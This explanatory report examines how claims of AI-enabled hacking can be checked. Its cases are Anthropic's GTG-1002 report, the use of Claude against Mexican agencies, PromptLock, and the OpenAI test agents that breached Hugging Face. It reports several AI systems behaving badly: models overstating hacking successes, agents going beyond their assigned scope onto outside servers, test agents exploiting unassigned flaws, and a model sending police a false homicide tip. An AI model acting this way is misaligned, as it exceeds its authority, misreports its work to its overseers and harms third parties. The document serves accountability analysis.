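A lab's records of a customer can include prompts, the model's outputs, login times, network addresses and payment details. If the customer runs the model as an agent, the lab may also have the results that the customer's software sends back after each command. These records are good evidence of what the customer asked for and what the model wrote.

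An AI lab's platform records are weaker evidence of what happened to the target than of what the attacker asked the model to do, partly because the model's output can include false claims of success. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how Claude's output to the hackers included claims of obtaining credentials that turned out not to work, and public information presented as a critical discovery. A lab that counted victims from Claude's summaries would count too many. Labs also can't see what an attacker does with other tools or another company's model.

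Account details can point to the wrong person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a French-speaking hacktivist who worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys (the credentials that programs use to call a model) and rotated them to blend in with the owners' traffic. In such a case, the name and payment card on the account belong to the key's owner, who is also a victim.

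Even hackers can be wrong about which model they used. Anthropic found a group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model. A hacker who bought this access might sincerely say they had used Claude, and Anthropic would have no record of their requests.

### GTG-1002

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, had used Claude to spy on companies and governments. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September and spent ten days mapping it while banning accounts and notifying affected organizations.

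The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, and Anthropic says it "validated a handful of successful intrusions". It doesn't give the exact number or explain how it validated them. The claim is well supported if Anthropic asked the victims to check their logs, but if it judged only from the transcripts, it may have counted successes that Claude falsely reported.

Anthropic's best-known claim is that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It based this on the volume, speed and pattern of requests, which at times reached several operations per second. As at Hugging Face, speed alone rules out a person typing but not a script. But Anthropic could also read Claude's replies, which makes its evidence much better than a victim's logs would be.

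The percentage is still hard to interpret, because Anthropic doesn't define a unit of work. In one of the report's two examples with times, Claude works for 1 to 4 hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, Claude works for 2 to 6 hours and a person for 5 to 20 minutes. The human share of the working time in these examples is therefore about 1% to 14%. The human share of the important decisions is much larger, because people chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack, and decided what data to take. The GTG-1002 case supports the claim that AI carried out most of the steps, but not that it ran the campaign by itself.

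The percentage also leaves out whatever people did outside Claude. Suppose Anthropic saw 100 hours of work, of which Claude did 85. If the hackers spent another 50 hours building their software and studying targets without Claude, Claude's share falls to 57%. Some of this unseen work did happen, since the hackers built a custom framework around Claude, and Anthropic thinks they handed their access to other teams afterward.

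Anthropic gives almost no evidence for blaming a state, though The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the company as having "high confidence" in the attribution. Anthropic's report describes the operation as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and lists government agencies, technology companies and chemical manufacturers among the targets. These details would fit a state group, a contractor, or criminals who sell access to others. The hackers mostly used open-source tools, which don't help to identify them.

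Anthropic has since made an argument that weakens this kind of inference. In September 2026, it wrote that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation", because AI lets individuals work at a level that used to require a state. The same report describes the 2025 campaign as "suspected" state-sponsored, though that may just be Anthropic's standard wording now, since it describes other groups that way too. Anthropic may well have had better evidence for its attribution, such as login addresses or links to a known group, and withheld it to avoid helping the hackers, but readers can't tell whether it did.

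### What the critics wanted

Security researchers criticized Anthropic mainly for naming no victims and publishing no indicators of compromise (IOCs). Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted by CyberScoop, said the report left little room for outside validation and described techniques that were "all off-the-shelf". A consultant quoted by The Stack complained that defenders had not received "a single IOC". BleepingComputer, a security news site, asked Anthropic for technical information about the attacks and got no answer.

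Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) is one of 34 reports that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, links to the case. The number of articles about Anthropic's report doesn't confirm its account, because they add no firsthand evidence.

There are some reasonable replies to the critics. Anthropic says it shared information with the authorities, industry partners and, where appropriate, affected organizations, so the people who most needed the details may have had them. It also agrees that the tools were ordinary but says the hackers' use of AI to coordinate them was new. Others told CyberScoop that the report confirmed their existing fears, which is a reason to take the claim seriously but doesn't verify it.

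Beaumont's point about ordinary tools makes the missing indicators less important for defense, because a list of the tools' fingerprints would protect few people if existing security products already detect them. But a list of the hackers' network addresses would have been very useful for verification. Any organization that suspected it was among the 30 could have searched its logs for them, without Anthropic having to name anyone. Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold victims' names, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic withheld the addresses.

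### What Anthropic publishes now

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including six cases of hacking or related crime. For five of the six, it lists indicators such as network addresses the attackers used, domains they controlled or identifiers of their Telegram groups. It also names several pieces of malware.

The exception is GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators who targeted about 50 organizations, including government agencies in several regions. This case is the most like GTG-1002, and outsiders again have no list to search for.

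The newer report is also more specific about results. Anthropic says the hacktivist with the stolen keys had 42 targets and got inside at least 14 of them. It writes that the operators who broke into an energy company "claimed" they could control electric-car chargers in customers' homes, which makes clear that Anthropic had not confirmed it. Anthropic describes autonomy in words, which is less quotable than "80 to 90 percent" but easier to understand. The descriptions range from use of Claude as an assistant to attacks that ran for days with little supervision, and Anthropic says that people still chose most targets and reviewed results.

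Anthropic also explains its attributions better. It links one group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence, citing an operator who spoke Russian, the methods, the choice of targets and a match with public reporting. Microsoft had described the group's technique for attacking hotel guests in a July 2026 account, two months before Anthropic's report. Microsoft therefore could not have copied its account from that report, though the companies may have exchanged information privately.

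Anthropic gives much more detail about the individual operators of GTG-10007 than it did for GTG-1002. It places them in the Chinese city of Changsha and identifies two as undergraduates, one of whom was applying for a job in offensive hacking at a security company. These details are better evidence of who the operators were than of whether a government directed them.

The lists are a limited check on AI-enabled intrusions. They came out up to nine months after the activity, by which time some victims will have deleted the relevant logs. More importantly, a company that finds one of the addresses in its logs learns only that the attacker's machine contacted its systems. The log entry doesn't show whether the attacker used Claude, so the company still has to rely on Anthropic's transcripts for that. Anthropic could help by giving each confirmed victim the section of the transcript that concerns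 it.

### The Mexican government agencies

In February 2026, the Israeli security startup Gambit Security reported that a hacker had used Claude and ChatGPT to break into Mexican government agencies. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), Gambit found publicly accessible evidence of the attack, including long conversations with Claude, while testing new ways to watch hackers online. The labs were therefore not the only source of evidence. Gambit announced the findings together with $61 million in funding.

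Both labs confirmed part of Gambit's claims. Anthropic said it had investigated them, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. OpenAI also banned accounts, but said its tools had refused the hacker's attempts to break its rules.

That is hard to reconcile with Gambit's technical report of 10 April. *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), a summary by the security company SOCRadar, describes a program that sent data from 305 tax authority servers to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and got back 2,597 intelligence reports. Both could be true if the model refused requests to attack systems but summarized the data, a task that might have looked like ordinary administration. OpenAI could settle this by saying whether those reports came from the accounts it banned.

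The alleged victims were much less willing to confirm anything. The losses in the table come from SOCRadar's summary, and the responses were reported by Claims Journal and SC Media.

| Organization | What the hacker allegedly took or reached | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Federal tax authority | 195 million taxpayer records; 305 servers | No immediate comment; dismissed the claim, according to SC Media |
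| National electoral institute | 13,800 voter card records | Had not identified any breach or unauthorized access in recent months |
| Jalisco state government | 50,000 patient records; 17,000 records of domestic violence victims; 37 database servers | Denied a breach and said that only federal networks were affected |
| State of Mexico government | 15.5 million vehicle records; 3.6 million property owner records | No immediate comment |
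| Michoacán state government | 2.28 million property records; 2,000 user accounts | No immediate comment |
| Tamaulipas state government | The system that manages staff accounts and permissions | No immediate comment |
| Mexico City civil registry | About 220 million civil records | No immediate comment |
| Monterrey water utility | 3,500 procurement records; 5,000 bid records | No immediate comment |
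| Mexico City health department | An email server | None reported; Claims Journal's February list of victims did not include it |

Mexico's national digital agency did not comment on the breaches either. Officials had said in December they were investigating breaches at public institutions, but Claims Journal could not establish whether these were related.

The denials differ in strength. The electoral institute said only that it had not identified a breach, which would also be true if its monitoring had missed one. Gambit claims a fairly small theft there, so the institute could easily have overlooked it. The voter records could also have come from another agency's copy, in which case both sides would be right.

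Jalisco's denial is more definite, but it conflicts with the tax authority's position. Jalisco said that federal networks were affected, while the tax authority, the federal agency at the center of the story, dismissed the claim. Jalisco probably doesn't know much about federal systems, so its statement is weak evidence against the tax authority. It knows its own systems better, and Gambit's claim about them is easy to test, because an outside forensic firm could look for the hidden software that Gambit says the hacker left at 20 state agencies.

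Gambit's count of 195 million taxpayer records exceeds Mexico's population of about 130 million. Companies, dead people and duplicates could account for the difference, but Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026) quotes Gambit's Eyal Sela describing the records as 195 million "identities", which sounds more like a count of people. The size of the theft is at least possible, since the total of 150 gigabytes Gambit gave in February would allow about 770 bytes per taxpayer record, enough for a few lines of text.

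Reports also differ on who did it. SOCRadar describes a single operator, while Live Science describes a small group. The transcripts may not be enough to tell which is right, because two people sharing an account look much like one person.

Gambit is more precise than Anthropic was about how much the AI did. It counted 1,088 prompts from the attacker and 5,317 commands that Claude carried out, across 34 sessions. That is about five commands per prompt, so a person was giving instructions throughout. Gambit says Claude generated and ran about 75% of the remote commands. This is close to Anthropic's figure for GTG-1002, but the two figures measure different things, so comparing them is little help in judging which attack was more autonomous.

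At Gambit's request, Dragos, another security company, which specializes in industrial systems, examined more than 350 files from the attack on the Monterrey water utility. Its report, *AI in the Breach*, concluded that the hacker had seriously compromised the utility's office network. Claude then found a server that could have led to the systems controlling water and drainage, but the attempt to get in failed. Dragos found no sign that the hacker had reached the control systems by any other route.

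Dragos's analysis is a useful check on Gambit's interpretation, and it kept the claim from being exaggerated into a report of an attack on the water supply. It is a weaker check on the evidence, because the files came from Gambit and the utility has not publicly confirmed the intrusion. If someone had planted the files for researchers to find, Dragos might have been fooled too. Planted files seem unlikely given the amount of material, and Anthropic's investigation makes them even less likely.

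According to SOCRadar, Gambit's full report also includes file fingerprints, network addresses and domains, which all nine organizations can search for in their own logs. Gambit found that the hacker went from Claude's first refusal to running code on a government server in 40 minutes. If the tax authority still has that server's logs from that day, it could check whether they contain the commands in Gambit's transcript.

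The AI part of Gambit's claim is well supported by both Gambit's files and the labs' account records. Intrusions at some of the agencies also seem likely, since a hacker would be unlikely to spend weeks processing data from servers that never responded. The claim about the electoral institute has the least support. None of the organizations has publicly given a technical reason for doubting Gambit's evidence.

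### When attackers leave their files in the open

Gambit was lucky to find the conversations, and another security company, CloudSEK, had similar luck. It investigated an operation active in July 2026 after finding that the attacker had left a home folder open to anyone on the internet. The folder contained more than 100,000 files, including transcripts of AI agents' sessions, stolen credentials and a folder for each target.

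Unlike a provider's records, files like these can show the use of several companies' models, along with the attacker's own scripts and the data that came back from the targets. They also let a researcher make a claim about AI without help from any lab.

The cases that outsiders can check best come only from attackers who made a mistake. A careful group that ran an open-weight model on its own machines would leave neither a publicly accessible folder nor an account at an AI lab. These cases may therefore make hackers who use AI look less competent than they are, and overstate how many of them use commercial models.

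### PromptLock

On 27 August 2025, the Slovak security company ESET said it had discovered PromptLock, which it called the first AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. PromptLock used a language model to write parts of its code while it ran. ESET (2025) described it as a proof of concept, but added that "the threat it represents is very real".

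PromptLock was a university research project. Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at New York University's engineering school, and his colleagues built it to show that a language model could carry out a ransomware attack. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, the confusion arose because the team had uploaded its prototype to VirusTotal, where ESET found it.

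The researchers contacted ESET and pointed to their paper, according to SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real*. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* dates this contact to two days after the announcement. ESET then posted a follow-up on X saying that PromptLock was not fully working malware that anyone had deployed, according to The Hacker News (2025).

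ESET correctly described how PromptLock used a language model, and even noticed that the program looked like a prototype. But ESET could not tell from the code who had written it or whether anyone had used it. A file's presence on VirusTotal proves only that somebody uploaded it. To show that criminals were using PromptLock, ESET would have needed a victim, a ransom demand or traces of the program on a machine whose owner had not infected it on purpose.

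No AI lab could have used its account records to correct the claim about PromptLock, because the malware ran on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and OpenAI would not have seen the prompts. The correction came quickly because the people who wrote PromptLock were academics who wanted credit for their work. If it had been written by criminals, or by a company secretly testing its own defenses, PromptLock might still be on lists of real AI attacks.

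### The 80% figure

A much broader claim came from *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (2025), a working paper by researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security. They looked at about 2,800 ransomware incidents and attributed roughly 80% of those in 2024 to groups that used AI. Others shortened this to "80% of ransomware attacks use AI".

Beaumont, the same researcher who criticized Anthropic's report, checked the paper against what he knew from tracking ransomware groups. He objected that it gave no evidence for listing nearly every major group as using AI. It even included Emotet, well-known malware that had been out of use for years. MIT Sloan took the paper off its website after the criticism and said it was working on an update.

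Beaumont compared the paper's list of groups with public knowledge about them and looked for the evidence behind each entry, which didn't require access to private records. This showed that the 80% figure had no support, but it couldn't show what the true figure was.

The method would have been unreliable even with a correct list, because it counted all of a group's attacks as AI-enabled if the group used AI at all. Suppose four groups carry out 200 attacks each, and other groups, which don't use AI, carry out another 200. If each of the four uses AI in a single attack, the method counts 800 of the 1,000 attacks, or 80%, as AI-enabled, although only four, or 0.4%, involved AI.

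An accurate count would need evidence from each attack, which nobody has for most attacks. A ransomware victim usually has locked files, a ransom note and some logs, none of which normally reveal whether the attacker wrote the software or the note with a chatbot. Researchers could instead take a random sample of incidents in which investigators had recovered the attackers' own files, and report the percentage that showed signs of AI use. The sample would be small and would over-represent careless attackers, but readers would know which group of incidents the percentage described.

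## What a report to the police achieves

Police can demand records that victims, journalists and outside researchers can only ask for. A police report can therefore be a great help in checking a claim of an AI-enabled intrusion, provided the police act on it and the results become public. The report alone does not confirm the claim, though press accounts often treat it as confirmation.

### What the police can do with a report

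A report creates a dated record of what the victim believed. Knowingly lying to a US federal agency is a crime, so a company that invents or exaggerates an attack in such a report risks prosecution. But victims tend to report in the first few days, when they know least. If Hugging Face told the police what it told the public on 16 July, it reported a real intrusion but could not say which model was behind it or who was running the model.

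The police can also stop other companies from deleting evidence. Under the US Stored Communications Act, an investigator can send a preservation request to a company that provides communications or computing services, without going to a judge. The company must keep the records it already has for 90 days, and for another 90 if the investigator renews the request, but it doesn't have to hand them over yet.

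A police request to preserve records could have been useful at Modal. Hugging Face had copied the agents' logs from a Modal customer's machine while shutting down the intrusion, so it could have told the police about that machine by 16 July. A request sent that day would have protected Modal's records until 14 October, or until 12 January 2027 with a renewal. Many services would have deleted their connection logs long before then. The public record doesn't show whether anyone sent a request.

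This kind of request is designed for a provider's records about its customers, so it is a poor fit for OpenAI's transcripts of its own tests. State officials tried to protect those transcripts with a letter. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI in early August to keep everything "relating in any way to the July 2026 intrusion of Hugging Face". After such a letter, a company would struggle to explain a missing transcript as routine deletion.

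US investigators need stronger legal authority to obtain more private records. A subpoena is enough for a customer's name, payment details, login times and network addresses. Other account records usually require a court order, and stored files and messages generally require a search warrant. Investigators might need only a subpoena to find out whether anyone besides OpenAI's agents had been using the account at Organization 1. Hugging Face could sue and seek some of the same records, but the Act generally bars a provider from giving a customer's stored files to a private party without the customer's consent.

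The public may see none of what an investigation finds. The US Justice Department generally doesn't confirm or deny that an investigation exists, and grand jury rules require secrecy from prosecutors and investigators, but usually not from witnesses. A company that receives a subpoena can often say so unless a court has ordered it not to, so a company that says "we can't comment on an open investigation" may be choosing not to comment. If prosecutors bring no charges, the evidence usually isn't made public.

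### The FBI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it had "reported this incident to law enforcement agencies". It didn't name the agencies or give a date. In late July, Reuters' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reported, citing a single unnamed source, that Hugging Face had called the FBI by the time OpenAI contacted it about the hack. Reuters could not establish whether the FBI had opened an investigation.

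Hugging Face announced in a public post on 16 July that it had reported the attack to the police. OpenAI's staff found the first clear signs of their agents' involvement on the weekend of 18 and 19 July. The post therefore establishes that some police agency heard about the attack before OpenAI understood its own part in it. The anonymous source adds only that the FBI was one of the agencies. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters story contained "several inaccuracies" but declined to specify them, according to CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*.

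Other outlets made the claim firmer as they repeated it:

- Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* credited "people familiar with the breach investigation", though Reuters had one source for the call.
- Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* said that Hugging Face "had already contacted the FBI", with no mention of how many sources there were.
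- Paganini (2026), in *Reuters*, wrote that OpenAI discovered the breach "only after FBI involvement".

Nothing in the Reuters story supports the idea that the FBI investigated the attack, let alone that it led OpenAI to the answer, though a reader of the last version could easily think either.

The FBI declined to comment to Reuters, and declined again when Combs asked a different question, whether OpenAI had told federal authorities. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), published a week after OpenAI's announcement, reported the same response and still listed "if and when" Hugging Face had told the FBI among the unknowns. The FBI would probably have declined to comment whether it was running a full investigation or had filed the report and done nothing more, so its silence isn't evidence of either.

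| What the public hears | What it establishes | Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
| The victim says it told the police | The victim made a report by that date, if it is telling the truth | Yes, on 16 July |
| The police confirm receiving a report | That the report exists | Nothing public |
| The police confirm an investigation | Investigators think a crime may have occurred | Nothing public |
| The police name a culprit | The agency's own conclusion, sometimes without the evidence | Nothing public |
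| A grand jury indicts someone | Probable cause, on evidence the defense has not yet challenged | No charge announced |
| A court convicts someone | Proof beyond reasonable doubt, or a guilty plea | None |

The police report counts against the suspicion that the two companies arranged the story for publicity, because a company involved in such a plan would have been foolish to call the police. It is also good evidence that Hugging Face took the intrusion seriously before it knew a famous lab was involved. But Hugging Face would presumably have reported an ordinary human hacker too, so the report doesn't support the claims that an AI carried out the intrusion or that it acted alone.

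Authorities sometimes announce criminal investigations that involve AI. The Florida Attorney General announced one after prosecutors read conversations between ChatGPT and a man accused of a fatal shooting at Florida State University. In the Hugging Face case, the public action has been civil or political. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced that Alabama had issued a subpoena, and *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reported that a US senator had opened an inquiry. A private lawsuit followed in September. Its central claim, quoted in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI says the suit is without merit.

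California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state accuses the company of unfair business practices and of being a public nuisance, and wants penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). These are an official's allegations, and no court has tested them yet. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

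### How rarely a report leads to a charge

Most victims of hacking never go to the police. From July 2022, the FBI had secret access to the network of Hive, a ransomware gang, and could see the gang's own list of victims. When the FBI shut Hive down in January 2023, FBI director Christopher Wray said that only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported to law enforcement. This figure covers only one gang, but it is probably more reliable than most, because surveys depend on companies admitting that they didn't report an attack.

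Few reported cybercrimes lead to an arrest. The think tank Third Way estimated in *To Catch a Hacker* (2018) that about three in 1,000 complaints did. The estimate is old and the complaints include a lot of online fraud, so the rate for intrusions could be higher or lower. If about one in five victims reports the crime, the estimate suggests that fewer than one in 1,000 victims would see an arrest.

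So the lack of a charge is almost no evidence that an intrusion didn't happen. If 1,000 companies each truthfully reported an intrusion, roughly three of those reports would lead to an arrest.

The usual obstacles to prosecuting a hacker are that nobody can identify them or that they live in a country that won't cooperate. OpenAI identified itself and has offices in San Francisco, so neither applies, and the obstacle is instead the law. Timnit Gebru, who runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, wrote after the announcement that she "would have thought someone would go to prison", as Combs reported.

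### Whose intent?

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and the closest UK equivalent is the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Both have offenses in which recklessness can replace intent, but only for part of the offense.

| Offense | What a person must intend or know | What recklessness can cover |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA, obtaining information | Intentionally accesses a computer without authorization | Nothing |
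| CFAA, intentional damage | Knowingly transmits code or commands, and intends unauthorized damage | Nothing |
| CFAA, reckless damage | Intentionally accesses a computer without authorization | The damage |
| UK Act, section 1 | Intends to get access, and knows it is unauthorized | Nothing |
| UK Act, section 3 | Does something to a computer, knowing it is unauthorized | Impairing the computer |

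Authorization is the easier element to apply. Hugging Face plainly had not allowed anyone to run code on 41 of its servers. Some of the agents' credentials had been exposed publicly, but finding a credential doesn't give anyone the right to use it. Authorization is less clear for the Modal customer's application. US courts have been reluctant to treat visiting a web page that is open to everyone as unauthorized access, and running commands on an unprotected machine falls somewhere between that and bypassing access controls. It could therefore matter in court whether the application had no login or a weak key, which is still unresolved.

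Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes an AI agent whose reasoning included the line "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope". The agent then decided to continue because the task was impossible and other agents were doing it. A similar entry in a human hacker's diary would help a prosecutor, but a court can't convict a model because it is not a legal person.

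Prosecutors would need to find a person or company with the necessary intent. That is difficult because, as KQED notes, the models "were told to hack", but not to break into another company's servers. OpenAI meant them to attack practice targets, which it was entitled to have them do.

Voss (2026), in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, a software developer's long and admittedly amateur review of the law, concludes that there is nobody to charge. A company normally answers for crimes its employees commit on the job, but a model isn't an employee. Someone who orders a dog to attack is guilty because the order supplies the intent, but nobody gave such an order here. Voss finds this conclusion correct but absurd, because if a person builds a bot, tells it to make as much money as possible and it robs a bank, surely somebody has committed a crime.

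*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, argues that prosecutors have a plausible case under the CFAA's reckless-damage offense. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish think a company could be showing reckless disregard of a known risk if it switches off safeguards and runs a highly capable hacking model with even restricted access to outside networks. They also cite an executive order of June 2026 that tells the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. However, the order creates no new offense, and they acknowledge that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

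Prosecutors' best precedent is the Morris worm case. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It spread much faster than he had planned and crashed machines at universities and military sites. Morris argued on appeal that he had not meant to cause damage. In 1991 the court ruled that this didn't matter, because the law required only that he intended the unauthorized access. His sentence was probation, community service and a fine.

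The comparison helps a prosecutor because Morris was found guilty even though he didn't choose each computer the worm entered or want the harm it caused. Its limit is that he wrote the worm to get into computers he had no right to use, and the court relied on that intent. The equivalent at OpenAI would be an employee who told the agents to get into any system they could find. Cohen and colleagues also cite a 2021 case in which Porsche sent cars a software update that caused unintended damage, but it has the same limit, because Porsche meant to access the cars.

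The recklessness theory therefore seems incomplete, because the reckless-damage offense requires intentional unauthorized access, however careless OpenAI was. A prosecutor could argue that staff deliberately avoided learning what the agents were doing, which courts sometimes treat as knowledge. That argument would be weak on the published facts, but a single internal message could change that, and nobody outside OpenAI has seen its internal messages.

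### How much did OpenAI know?

Evidence of carelessness would still matter in a civil case, and perhaps under a future criminal law. Voss emphasizes the paper that introduced ExploitGym, published in May with OpenAI employees among its authors. GPT-5.5 captured 210 of the test's hidden flags, but 90 of them (43%) didn't count because it had used a different flaw from the assigned one. When switched on, OpenAI's normal safety filters blocked 88.2% of attempts before the model took any action, and the rest got no further than initial exploration.

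The paper shows that OpenAI knew the filters worked and that agents would take shortcuts. It doesn't support Voss's suggestion that OpenAI had predicted "exactly this behavior", because using the wrong flaw on a practice machine is very different from breaking into a stranger's servers.

The alert of 27 June is better evidence that responders didn't care about the risk, because they learned then that agents were using Artifactory to reach other systems, and they let the run continue. But OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July it removed the credential the agents had shared, blocked the vulnerable routes and limited the requests the agents could make. People who don't care about a risk don't usually take such steps, though OpenAI might have waited longer than a day before restarting the tests.

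OpenAI's defenders compare the test to removing a car's brakes for a crash test, which doesn't make the crash a crime. The analogy works only as long as the car stays on the test track. According to Voss's summary, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would make developers pay for such damage however careful they had been. The law already does this for damage caused by explosives and wild animals. The CFAA's provision for civil suits wouldn't make developers pay in this way, because it excludes claims about negligently designed software.

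Prosecutors were cautious in a somewhat similar case. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, they charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. They declined to charge Uber, even though it had disabled the car's factory emergency braking. In OpenAI's tests, no one had a role like the safety driver's.

A British prosecutor would face much the same problem. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act, the intent doesn't have to be directed at any particular computer, so OpenAI's staff couldn't defend themselves just by saying they had never thought of Hugging Face. But the prosecutor would still have to prove that they intended to get access they knew was unauthorized. *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, identifies a possible gap in the Act for people who negligently or recklessly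 release a system that causes harm. Parliament could create a new offense to cover them, though a broad one might also apply to security researchers whose tools do something unintended.

On the published evidence, Voss is probably right that a criminal charge over the break-in would fail. Stronger proof that an agent acted on its own weakens the criminal case against the people who ran it. OpenAI therefore has a legal interest in the autonomy claim, which matters when checking it, even though the transcripts support it. The interest is smaller in California civil cases, because a law in force since January 2026 bars defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The people who used Claude to hack Mexican agencies would not have this defense in a criminal case, because they told it what to attack.

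A trial would have been very useful to outsiders, because prosecutors would have had to show how they obtained each record and defense experts could have looked for gaps. Hugging Face doesn't seem to want one. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent. US prosecutors don't need a victim's permission to bring charges, but they would need Hugging Face's logs and testimony from its staff.

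### Binance: the FBI names the hackers

In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI had blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. The Hugging Face case has no such official finding of who was responsible.

The account of AI's role came from Binance. According to Futurism, the company's investigation described months of preparation, with sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The tool was Binance's own, and the security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that everything else in the attack could have been done without AI. It is unclear whether AI's role was substantial, so the theft may not be an AI-enabled intrusion. A headline saying that the FBI had confirmed a North Korean AI attack would combine the FBI's finding with the victim's.

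Outsiders can also check the two claims to different degrees. Many cryptocurrency transactions are public, so independent analysts can often follow stolen money and compare its route with earlier thefts. After hackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025, the FBI blamed the same group and published a list of the addresses holding the funds. Binance presumably holds the records of what the hijacked tool did, and readers can't look those up.

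In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, there is extensive evidence of AI's role and the culprit has identified itself, but the police have said nothing.

### Philadelphia: the police receive a false tip

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false homicide tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

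The police received the tip in this case, so they could confirm part of the story from their own records. If they kept the submission, its text and time should match Anthropic's transcript. A match would corroborate that part of the story, because neither side could have copied the other's record when the tip arrived. This check would be impossible without Anthropic, because a false tip typed by a person would have looked much the same to the police.

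Although the tip was not an intrusion, applying criminal law to it would raise the same problem, because Pennsylvania's offense of making a false report requires a person to know the information is false.

Police files contain whatever people, and now AI models, send in. This tip was filtered out as spam. If a detective had believed it and questioned someone about a murder, Anthropic's correction, which came two months later, would have been too late to prevent that.

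## What laws, subpoenas and legislators can force into the open

Some laws require companies to report incidents without being asked, and state officials and legislators, like the police, can demand records. Mandatory reports are useful evidence because a company has to write them quickly and risks a penalty for not reporting. But the public rarely sees them, and California officials decided that the July attack on Hugging Face did not trigger the state's reporting law for AI developers.

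| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest AI models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A yearly anonymized summary, from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of the largest AI models | Much the same as in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | A yearly anonymized summary, from 2028 |
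| EU AI Act | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The European Commission's AI Office | Normally nothing |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | The organization responsible for the personal data | A breach that may put people at risk | 72 hours after learning of it, where feasible | A national data protection authority | Normally nothing, but the people affected hear directly if the risk is high |
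| US securities rules | Companies listed in the US | A material cybersecurity incident | Four business days after deciding it is material | Securities and Exchange Commission | The whole filing |
| US critical-infrastructure law | Mainly larger companies in critical sectors, once a final rule takes effect | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Anonymized summaries |

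### Why California's law did not apply

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
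- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition specifically includes cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. The agents' behavior in July fits both descriptions, but nobody was hurt and the known losses were far below $1 billion.

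Only the law's deception clause could plausibly have applied. The law excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", but only from that clause. ExploitGym's creators built it to measure how well models hack practice machines, not whether they deceive OpenAI. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law doesn't exempt internal testing in general, and the reporting form has to include a question about whether an incident involved internal use of a model.

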